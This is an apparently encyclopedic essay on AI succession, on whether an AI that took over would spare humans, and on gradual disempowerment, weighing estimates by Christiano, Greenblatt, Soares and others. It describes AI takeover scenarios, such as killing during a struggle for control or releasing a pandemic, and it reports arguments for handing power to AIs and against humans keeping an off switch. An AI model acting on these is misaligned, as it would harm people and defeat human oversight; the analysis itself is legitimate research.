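On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of the harm involved in going extinct. Parfit discussed a case in which everyone freely chooses to have no children. On this view, that extinction would not be bad if it hurt nobody, even if a superintelligence had persuaded people by honest argument. Torres mostly favours this view but stresses that the violent death of 8 billion people would be almost unimaginably terrible. A *further-loss view*, such as Parfit's, adds that being extinct is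 bad too, because of what humanity would never achieve or enjoy. A *pro-extinctionist view* holds that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, would accept extinction only if people brought it about by choosing not to have children.

Torres applied these views to extinction. They lead to different judgements about a future in which humans survive but are sidelined. An equivalence theorist may see nothing bad in being extinct because nobody is left for it to harm. Sidelined people still exist, and having no say harms them for as long as they resent it. An equivalence theorist could therefore judge centuries of resentful powerlessness to be worse than a painless extinction that everyone chose. The same theorist would much prefer comfortable powerlessness to a massacre, and might not object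 to it if the sidelined people were content.

For further-loss theorists, the answer depends on what they value. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler mentions singing, dancing, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would vanish with humanity, and sidelined people could keep all of them. Someone who wants science completed might be happy for the successors to do it, or might think it matters that humans do. Transhumanists hope people will become something greater than human, and if the successors prevented this, that hope could end as completely as it would in extinction.

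Pro-extinctionists would disagree about how to judge successors that sideline humanity. Some follow Arthur Schopenhauer in thinking that existence itself is bad. For them, sidelining only prolongs human life, and voluntary extinction would be better. Others point to particular miseries, such as hunger, which affects 735 million people. Successors who ended hunger and disease would remove much of their case for extinction. Those who want humans gone for the sake of other species might be satisfied with sidelining if the successors did less damage than people do.

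People who want to prevent "human extinction" may also mean different things by the term. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. If machines that met these definitions killed every member of *Homo sapiens*, humanity would technically survive. Torres compares such an event to genocide rather than omnicide, the murder of everyone. So among people who say they oppose human extinction, one could be trying to replace the species that another is trying to save.

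Torres has proposed more exact terms elsewhere. *Terminal extinction* means that our species disappears forever, and *final extinction* means that it also leaves no successors. Moravec's future would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. *Normative extinction* means that humanity has successors, but they lack something very important.

### Successors without experiences

Successors might lack consciousness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels but with nobody who could benefit from them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Its machines might prove theorems and compose symphonies without feeling anything.

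In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander discusses what would make successors acceptable. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that existing AIs have nothing like these, and that future AIs may not need them. He would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals than a hive mind. A superintelligence with almost any goal would study physics, since even one that only wanted paperclips could use physics to make more of them, but it would have no such reason to care about music.

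The cosmologist Martin Rees can accept this objection because his support for succession is conditional. His interview with Faggella, *Martin Rees*, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Faggella also counts consciousness among the traits of a worthy successor. But humans would have to find out whether the machines were conscious before stepping aside. AIs trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not they have any, so their own reports are weak evidence of consciousness.

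Someone who maximizes expected value might accept replacement without knowing whether the successors are conscious. Let *q* be the probability that they are, *V* the value of their world if they are, and *H* the value of the human future they would replace. If an unconscious world is worth nothing, replacement has the higher expected value when *qV* > *H*. At *q* = 10%, the successors' world would have to be worth more than ten times the human one. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers beings capable of so much more happiness than humans that they might deserve far more moral weight. If such beings made *V* a million times *H*, replacement would have the higher expected value even if *q* were one in 100,000.

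Nobody has to bet on the successors being conscious if humans can exist alongside them. If the successors are unconscious, surviving humans could still live lives worth living, and being merely sidelined would be far better for them than extinction. If the successors are conscious and flourishing in enormous numbers, human survival would add little to total well-being, though it would still matter a great deal to the humans.

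Futurism accuses successionists of inconsistency for treating humanity as an expendable stepping-stone while also giving humans and other conscious beings an important role in the universe. Successionists can consistently value people for what they make possible. But if successors matter because they are conscious and intelligent, humans matter for the same reasons, and would still matter even if successors were worth more.

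### Values and consent

Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good values. Carlsmith illustrates this with the example of a program built to lose at chess. Hanson answers that AIs will inherit their values from human culture. But they would also learn about conquest and cruelty from that culture, and a machine can describe a value accurately without holding it.

An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, proposes handing power to AIs that reflect carefully on philosophy. It argues that these AIs would be more likely than humans or unreflective AIs to answer important moral questions correctly, and less likely to make horrendous mistakes. People would still have to decide which AIs reason well about ethics. People can sometimes check a mathematical proof that they could never have found, but they have no agreed method for checking a surprising moral conclusion.

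Patel suggested a more modest aim. Parents don't know what their children will face or what the final truth about morality is, he said, but they can teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he saw no reason for that to stop parents from giving their children a good education.

Sutton also uses the comparison with children to question whether people should control AIs at all. In a press article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did something wrong. Most would be horrified. But the comparison has the same weakness as Brin's plan to foster AIs in human homes, because the law can restrain grown children but might not restrain a superintelligence.

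Even a voluntary succession would affect people who hadn't agreed to it. If 99% of today's 8 billion people voted to hand over power, 80 million would lose their say against their will. Defenders can reply that no generation has needed everyone's permission to change the world, and that democracies impose majority decisions all the time. But voters can usually reverse a decision, while a permanent handover would bind both the people who voted for it and their children, who had no vote.

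Forethought's essay replies that, if the expected number of future beings counts, keeping humans in power would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. This argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that beings who may never exist have no claim to a vote. It is harder to dismiss if conscious AIs already exist and humans exclude them from every decision.

It is also hard to tell whether people have consented to a change that comes through many small decisions. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* pointed out that AIs could displace humans without violating anyone's property rights. Each firm might choose the cheaper worker and each customer the better service, and everyone might agree to every transaction without agreeing to the overall result. Someone who objects to succession only when it violates property rights would have no grounds to object.

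## Would AI systems that took over leave humans alive?

People who hand over power by choice, or bargain it away step by step, may be able to set some terms, but after a takeover, what happens to people depends on the AI systems' goals. A negative singularity is a rare exception to extinction if those systems would almost always kill everyone, but one of the most likely results of losing control if they would often let people live.

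People could die in the struggle for control, or later, once the AI systems that won no longer faced any threat. An AI that cared slightly about humans might still kill billions of them to gain control, and one that took over without violence might later make the planet too hot for humans to live on.

### The case for extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they don't assume that the machines would hate anyone. Soares told Clearer Thinking in an interview that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

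*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) describes how an AI truly indifferent to all sentient life might kill humans by using living things for energy. Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning the life in a square metre yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area. If so, burning all life on Earth would yield only about as much energy as the planet receives from ten days of sunlight, and the AI could do it only once. But an indifferent AI would take anything that yielded more energy than collecting it required. A slightly faster start might also let its probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

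The AI might also kill people as a side effect of its other activities. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, considered heat and pollution from rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger. Suppose machine industry started at humanity's present energy use, about 20 trillion watts, and doubled it every year. By a rough calculation, within thirteen years its waste heat would match the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 120,000 trillion watts. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the heat would raise that temperature by about 19%, taking the Earth's average surface temperature from about 15°C to nearly 70°C.

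Soares's other reason was that humans, having just built one superintelligence, might build a second that could threaten the first. He thought it would be easier to take humans apart than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman answered that even several superintelligent guards for each human would use little energy compared with what human bodies need.

People who hope that AI would spare humans often point out that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares replied that cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn their atoms into something more useful than a cow. Machines now do the work horses once did, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. An AI that liked having humans around would also keep them alive, but Soares doubted that anyone knew how to build such an AI.

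He acknowledged that his argument about indifference doesn't show that AI will probably kill everyone unless AI is also likely to be indifferent, and he didn't try to prove in the post that it is. Many of his critics accept that an all-powerful and completely indifferent AI would kill people, but they doubt that AI would be completely indifferent.

### What it would cost to spare everyone

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans.

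Sunlight gives a simple way to see why the figure might be so small. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Geometry gives the same answer. At the Earth's distance *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and the Earth blocks a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius. The Earth's share is therefore

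*r*² / 4*d*².

With *r* at 6,400 kilometres and *d* at 150 million kilometres, this also comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI with collectors all around the Sun could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and lose less than a billionth of its energy. Keeping only the people alive could take even less energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies use 800 billion watts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take much more energy than their bodies use.

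The AI would probably lose more from delay than from leaving Earth its sunlight. To keep the Earth habitable, it would have to build more slowly or move its industry elsewhere first, and some distant galaxies would pass out of reach in the meantime. Toby Ord has estimated that the part of the universe humanity could ever affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. At that rate, an AI with similar reach would lose about one part in 60 billion from a month's delay. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thought it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

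How well people lived would depend on how many resources the AI was willing to use for them. Greenblatt thought that protecting the whole Earth would take more resources than protecting people's bodies, and that storing people as uploads would take even fewer, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total. An AI with a very slight wish to prevent deaths might boil the oceans and keep everyone alive in a shelter.

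### A small share is not a reason

Yudkowsky doesn't think a superintelligence would spare the Earth just because these fractions are tiny. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he compared asking for a gap in the collectors to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault had about $170 billion, so $77 was the same share of his wealth as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. He could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to send the money to any particular stranger.

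Yudkowsky also doesn't expect humans to be able to buy their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes more of the buns, Sylvania makes more of the hot dogs, and they trade, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But this assumes that Sylvania continues to exist and keeps its land. If Freedonia could seize the land and get more from it than from trading, Ricardo's result would give it no selfish reason to hold back. Being able to do useful work also doesn't guarantee earning enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay.

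Yudkowsky argued that companies would not settle for easygoing superintelligences that used only as much sunlight as they needed. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he said, the company would call it a failure and build another. The most profitable systems would be those that kept working at hard problems. Even if many AIs used little sunlight, a single one that sought more could surround the Sun unless the others stopped it.

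Commenters on the essay thought Arnault was a poor example. He has given roughly $100 million to charity, which is about 0.06% of $170 billion, or more than a million times the share in Yudkowsky's comparison. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would give a little to the less fortunate would have been right. One commenter also pointed out that humans would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift.

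Neither point refutes Yudkowsky's narrow claim. Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and Yudkowsky had written that Arnault could spend $77 on anything "if he wanted to". Leaving humans alive would take few of an AI's resources, but that matters only if the AI has some reason to do it. If it does, even a very weak reason could be enough.

### Whether an AI would care a little

Christiano argued that an AI could easily have some weak reason to keep humans alive. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on endangered species, on strangers, and on gods that many people doubt exist. Human preferences are a jumble of concerns, and if an AI's preferences were similarly messy, there would be many chances for one of them to favour the humans who built it.

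Christiano also pointed to humans, the only highly intelligent species available to study. Humans often treat weaker creatures badly, but they care somewhat about what those creatures want, even though they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for behaving kindly. Christiano saw no strong argument that human evolution would produce a little kindness and AI training none. He could accept a 50% chance that AI wouldn't care at all, but not 90%.

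A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave an example of how little an AI could care about humans and still spare them. Suppose the AI loses 1 point for each living human it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star it lets humans use. Killing all 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing them. Once everyone was safe, humans would get almost nothing else, because the AI would always gain more by using a star itself than by letting them use it.

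The reader thought there was only about a 1% chance that training would produce an AI with such convenient values. The reader argued that if developers could make an AI care about real people even this much, they would probably have shaped its values well enough to prevent a takeover.

In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care only a tiny amount about humanity to spare it, but thought that getting it to care a little was the same problem as getting it to care completely. He compared this to having a computer run Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11.

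The comparison works if caring about humans at all requires a complete and correct description of what is good for them, but not killing people who already exist may be a much simpler aim. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of other beings. It might then leave humans alone because they were already there, without wanting to create more of them or having any opinion about how they should live.

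Soares doubted that an AI's kindness would resemble human kindness. In an earlier post, *Niceness is unnatural*, he argued that human niceness depends on many details of how people evolved, and that a very different mind would probably fill in those details differently. The book's online supplement *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It may have other reasons for acting that way, and those reasons might not lead it to spare anyone once it had power.

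An AI could also care about something close to humans and still get rid of the actual humans. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something human-like, but he expected it to build a version it preferred. Dog breeding is a small example, since people who liked wolves enough to keep them ended up with pugs, which no wolf would have chosen for its descendants.

Christiano answered that people who want to help a creature usually stop when they see that it hates their help. He thought that only a person with unusual moral views would replace the creature with a better one and call this kindness. Soares said their exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might warp existing humans to suit its preferences rather than kill them. If he is right, extinction is less likely but a negative singularity is more likely.

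The behavior of today's AI systems can't settle this dispute. They can usually discuss kindness fluently and are often helpful to their users, but none has had the power to dispose of humanity without risk to itself. A system that needs people's approval has a reason to treat them well whether or not it cares about them.

### Reasons that come from outside

An AI that cared nothing for humans might spare them because someone else would reward it, such as aliens it might one day meet who valued humanity's survival. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, who might then put the people in something like a zoo. He doesn't think this is what most people hope for when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

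Christiano and Greenblatt also take seriously acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate might each predict what the other would do and act as though they had made a bargain. Suppose humans kept control in some other part of a very large universe. They could simulate AIs that believed they had just defeated humanity, and reward the ones that treated the humans well. An AI that had really won couldn't be certain it wasn't in such a simulation. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a thousandth of a universe by sparing humans, its expected gain would be a billionth of a universe, which roughly makes up for what it would give up in the sunlight calculation.

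Soares wrote that one version of this reasoning had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. The reader who proposed the points example had more specific doubts. If people nearly always lose to AI, the few who win will have little to offer. The aliens would also have to care about humans in particular, because aliens who just liked happy beings might be equally satisfied with a trillion happy creatures of some other kind. The reader put the combined chance that trade with aliens would save humanity at 5 to 10%.

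An AI might also spare humans to protect its reputation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that other superintelligences would be wary of dealing with an AI that had destroyed its makers, so sparing them would be an easy way to look trustworthy. Another replied that a superintelligence would regard humans as a type of rock, unable to negotiate. If so, killing them might not harm the AI's reputation, just as few people would refuse to hire a builder for having broken rocks. The argument therefore depends on whether other superintelligences would see killing humans as a betrayal.

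### When a little concern would not be enough

Even an AI that wanted humans to live might kill them or let them die. Greenblatt gave the example of an AI so impatient that it would rather kill everyone than wait a month. He added that such an AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover, since much of what it wanted might lose its value before the takeover finished. An AI might also never get round to saving people. Human organisations are bad at doing small tasks that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and an AI might be too.

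Christiano thought competition between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose two AI powers are equally strong and each doubles its industry every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect the Earth while the other continues, its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. The delay makes almost no difference to the universe as a whole, but the AI that paused may now lose a war. Each power might therefore destroy the human habitat even if both would prefer to preserve it. They could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, if each could check that the other kept its promise.

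Soares didn't expect long fights over resources because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That would remove the pressure to race, but it would also make everyone's survival depend on one system's preferences. If there were several AIs, at least one might care about humans and be strong enough to protect them.

### Deaths in the struggle for control

An AI's slight preference for keeping people alive could easily be too weak to save them during the takeover itself. Sparing humans might take only a billionth of the AI's resources once it has won, but doing so during the struggle might create a noticeable risk of losing everything.

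Weaker AIs might kill more people than stronger ones. An overwhelmingly powerful system could disarm humanity without much violence. A system only slightly stronger than its opponents might release a pandemic, or threaten cities and then attack one to show it was serious. If its hold on power was still insecure after it won, it might kill most of the survivors to prevent a revolt. But it might also need human allies for a while and kill fewer people to keep them. Greenblatt thought the struggle might kill almost nobody or most people.

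According to Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the book leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. An AI that tried and failed could still cause enormous loss of life, but humans would remain in control afterwards. By the definitions used so far, such a disaster would be neither extinction nor a negative singularity.

Killing most people is also much easier than killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in widely separated places and different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why no group could survive and adapt. A superintelligence that had already won could hunt down the last survivors, but it would need a reason to. It could also kill them by destroying the environment they lived in. Or the survivors might be too few or too scattered to have enough children, and extinction would come later.

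### Estimates that separate the outcomes

In 2023 Christiano published separate guesses for the probability of AI takeover, mass death and a ruined future. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans built and 7% for a later takeover by systems that those AIs built. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those 20 percentage points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars during a period of rapid change, accounted for the remaining 9.

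By Christiano's estimates, a takeover was about as likely as not to kill most people (11 points out of 22). He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within the same ten years, made up of the 22 points for takeover, 9 for other mass deaths, and 15 for failures such as a permanent dystopia. Outcomes in which most people survive account for 26 of the 46 points, but only 11 of those 26 involve a takeover, and the rest might not involve superintelligent successors.

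Christiano warned that his figures have only half a significant figure of precision, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. His estimates also date from 2023, before AI systems gained many of the abilities they have now.

Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if AI systems took over. He guessed that about 50% of people would die on average, and that there was a 25% chance of human extinction. He reached these numbers by considering each cause of death separately.

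| Cause of death | Estimated loss of life | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth after the takeover | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |
| An active wish to kill or drastically alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounded to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the average. The total is about 51%, in line with his headline figure of 50%. Because some takeovers in his account kill everyone and others kill almost nobody, this average doesn't mean that half the population would die in a typical takeover.

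The figure for industrial growth depends heavily on how likely an AI is to care at least a little about keeping humans alive. Greenblatt put the chance of at least a small motive to do so at 85%, and the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then adjusted this for AIs that cared a lot and for AIs that didn't want rapid industrial growth. The reader who disagreed with him put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the result from 68% to about 12%. Two people can therefore agree on what an AI would give up by sparing humans and still disagree about whether most of humanity would survive.

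Greenblatt called his notes "low-effort", and his estimates have changed. In a comment on Soares's post, he had given a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely given a takeover. He later edited the comment, lowering the chance of more than 99% dying to perhaps 20%.

His 50% includes some futures that would count here as negative singularities, because he defined death broadly. He counted people as dead if an AI altered them without their informed consent until they were effectively someone else, or in a way they would consider as bad as death. By this definition, an AI that rewired everyone to adore it would have killed them, even though their bodies would still be alive. He also left out takeovers in which uploads held an appreciable share of the power, although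 enhanced humans can be successors too.

Soares and his critics disagree partly about words. Shulman objected that it is deceptive to tell people they will almost certainly die if you really expect them to lose nearly all of the universe. He compared it to a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that he did expect something most people would call death, with bodies destroyed and perhaps some recording left behind. But he also said he wasn't confidently ruling out a small future for humanity somewhere.

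### What the surveys asked

Surveys collect the views of many more people, but most weren't designed to distinguish extinction from survival without power. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who feared that AI would kill everyone and someone who feared that it would keep everyone alive but powerless could both have answered 10%. The survey wave that AI Impacts published in September 2026 again combined both outcomes in one question.

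The word "similarly" also requires respondents to make a value judgement. Of two respondents who expect humans to be comfortable but sidelined, one might count that outcome and the other might leave it out as much less severe than extinction. A change in the answers over time could therefore reflect a change in what researchers expect or in how bad they think it would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 that measured AI risk by deaths. Experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The institute asked separately about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A takeover that killed no one but left 8 billion people permanently powerless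 wouldn't count as either.

In 2024 the institute published a study of why people disagree about AI risk. Eleven participants who were concerned about the risk and 11 who were sceptical estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. They also considered a wider range of severe harms over the next 1,000 years, including large falls in human well-being.

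| Survey and outcome | Who answered | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023: extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | AI researchers | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023: the same, because humans can't control advanced AI | AI researchers | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023: the same as the first, within 100 years | AI researchers | 5% |
| Tournament, 2022: extinction caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | 3% |
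| Tournament, 2022: extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Disagreement study, 2024: existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Concerned group | 20% |
| Disagreement study, 2024: existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Sceptical group | 0.12% |
| Disagreement study, 2024: wider severe harms over 1,000 years | Concerned group | 40% |
| Disagreement study, 2024: wider severe harms over 1,000 years | Sceptical group | 30% |

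The first two rows show how much wording can affect the answers. A disaster that happens because humans can't control AI is one kind of disaster that AI causes, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together. Yet the median answer for it was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the second wording may have brought a particular scenario to mind.

Subtracting the AI experts' 3% from the AI researchers' 5% doesn't give the chance that humans survive without power. The two groups contained different people, who answered in different years and under different definitions. The difference between two medians also needn't match what anyone in either group believes. Suppose everyone gives takeover a 10% chance, counts permanent disempowerment as similar to extinction, and sees no other danger from AI. People who agree with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after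 a takeover would answer 2.5% in the tournament and 10% in the AI Impacts survey. People who think a takeover always causes extinction would answer 10% in both. Distinguishing these views would require asking the same people both questions.

The last four rows show a similar problem. The concerned group's median is more than 160 times the sceptics' for the period to 2100, but only a third higher over 1,000 years. The sceptics may have thought that AI would do its worst damage after 2100, or that it was much more likely to make people miserable than to destroy them. Because the study changed the time limit and the list of outcomes together, we can't tell from these medians how much each change mattered.

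## Could humans be sidelined without any attack?

People could lose a little more influence each year, until what most of them wanted hardly mattered, even if AI systems did exactly what firms, governments and customers asked. Estimates of what a takeover would do to people start instead from machines seizing control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could be sidelined even if AI improves only in small steps and no system seeks power. They say economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because all three need people to keep going. Employers have a reason to look after people because they need workers who are fit to work, and governments do because they need taxpayers and soldiers. They suspect that this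 dependence does more for people than voting does, and think it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

### What economies, cultures and states need from people

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas get coffee to customers because they are paid to, and most customers can buy it because they earn money too. If AI systems did most of the work, consumers would no longer get their money from wages, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

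Firms would have good reasons to replace human workers with AI. A company can copy a trained AI system almost instantly, while a human expert takes years to train. The system works all night, and its owner pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms to hand over decisions such as whom to hire and where to invest, because a company that waits for a person to approve every decision will lose business to one that doesn't.

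Until now, ideas have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined its followers usually died out with them, or their community lost to a healthier neighbour. This safeguard was weak, and many cruel customs survived it, but it limited how much harm an idea could do and still spread. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an idea could spread among machines even while it hurt people.

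Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later AI systems. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

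*Gradual Disempowerment* treats the economy, culture and the state side by side. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, arguing that people get from it the values they use to govern the other two. It cites the effect of social media algorithms on politics as a sign that the process has begun. The evidence for that effect is mixed. Researchers changed what volunteers saw on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 American election and found little change in how polarised the volunteers were.

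States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the administration. Rulers who wanted productive workers and willing soldiers had to educate them and often give them rights. The autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in schooling, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies, watched the streets with AI and used autonomous weapons would have much less to fear from its citizens.

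"Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, give some idea of what might follow. Their governments need less tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to. But it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have used oil money to provide free health care and many secure government jobs. Their citizens are mostly comfortable but have little political power, which is closer to being sidelined than to being abused. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A state's source of income matters, but so do the institutions it has when the money arrives. However, Norway still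 relies on human taxpayers, soldiers and judges, so it is only a partial test of what an automated state would do.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to protect people from another only moves the problem. If machines took people's jobs, for example, voters could tell the government to tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the government would then live on its payments, so they would lose their economic hold over the state and the state would gain one over them. A government that protected people from harmful AI content would likewise need more power over what they read.

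Influence in one system, such as the economy, also easily becomes influence in another, such as politics, whatever its purpose. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway lawmakers and public opinion. An AI company with far larger profits could lobby for laws that let it automate more work, then spend the added profits on more lobbying. Each time, workers would have less money and fewer chances to strike, even if nobody wanted people to lose power.

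Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people are sidelined. They stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy and can't direct the rest. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get food and shelter because machine industry outbids them for land, energy and materials. This could end in extinction even after a peaceful start, and some people think it probably would. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 guessed that there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over the Earth and then die out through pollution, resource depletion or war.

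### Wages and horses

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $0.50, and anyone can rent as many machines as they like. No employer will pay a person more than $0.50 for that hour, so someone who works ten hours a day will earn at most $5 a day.

According to Ricardo's argument about trade, people could still have jobs even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or clean 5 rooms.

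| Task | Machine's output per hour | Cost per item by machine | Person's output per hour | Most a person can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 100 | $0.005 | 1 | $0.005 |
| Cleaning rooms | 10 | $0.05 | 5 | $0.25 |

The person is half as good as the machine at cleaning but a hundred times worse at writing, so cleaning is the person's comparative advantage. An employer will hire anyone who cleans for slightly less than $0.25 an hour. But ten hours of work at that wage earns less than $2.50, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people employed at wages too low to live on.

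The example depends on machines being plentiful. If chips or electricity ran short, firms would bid up the rent of a machine to what it could earn in its best use. If the rent were $50 an hour, cleaning a room by machine would cost $5, and a person who cleaned five rooms an hour could earn up to $25. People's wages would stay high until the supply of machines caught up with demand. Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, so $2.50 might buy a lot of software and entertainment. It might not buy much food or housing, because these need land and energy that the machines' owners could use for something else.

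Wages might even rise before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues show this in a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over the remaining human tasks one by one. At first, cheap machines make the work that still needs a person more valuable. Later, too many people compete for too few tasks, and wages collapse before the last task is automated. High wages in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

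Economists have long compared this prospect with the fate of working horses, whose labour came to be worth less than their feed. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over most of the animals' work, only about 3 million remained.

The comparison with horses fails in an important way because people, unlike horses, can buy shares in AI companies, vote to tax AI and pass laws that reserve some resources for themselves. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, 1% of its output, shared equally, would give everyone today's average income. Humans could therefore lose almost all of their share of the economy and still live decently, if they could keep that 1%. People who fear gradual disempowerment and those who don't disagree mainly about whether humans could keep it.

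### Competition that nobody chose

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described a similar process among uploads, which are copied human minds. In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads rent specialised software for parts of their thinking. An upload stops doing arithmetic because a rented module does it better, then rents a module for language and another to run its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose ground to more efficient rivals. Eventually there may be no whole minds left, and a highly advanced economy may run entirely on modules, with nobody conscious in it.

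In his other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but give up everything that isn't work. People enjoy music, jokes, friendship and sport partly because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not stay useful. The most competitive minds of the future might do dull work without a break and want nothing else.

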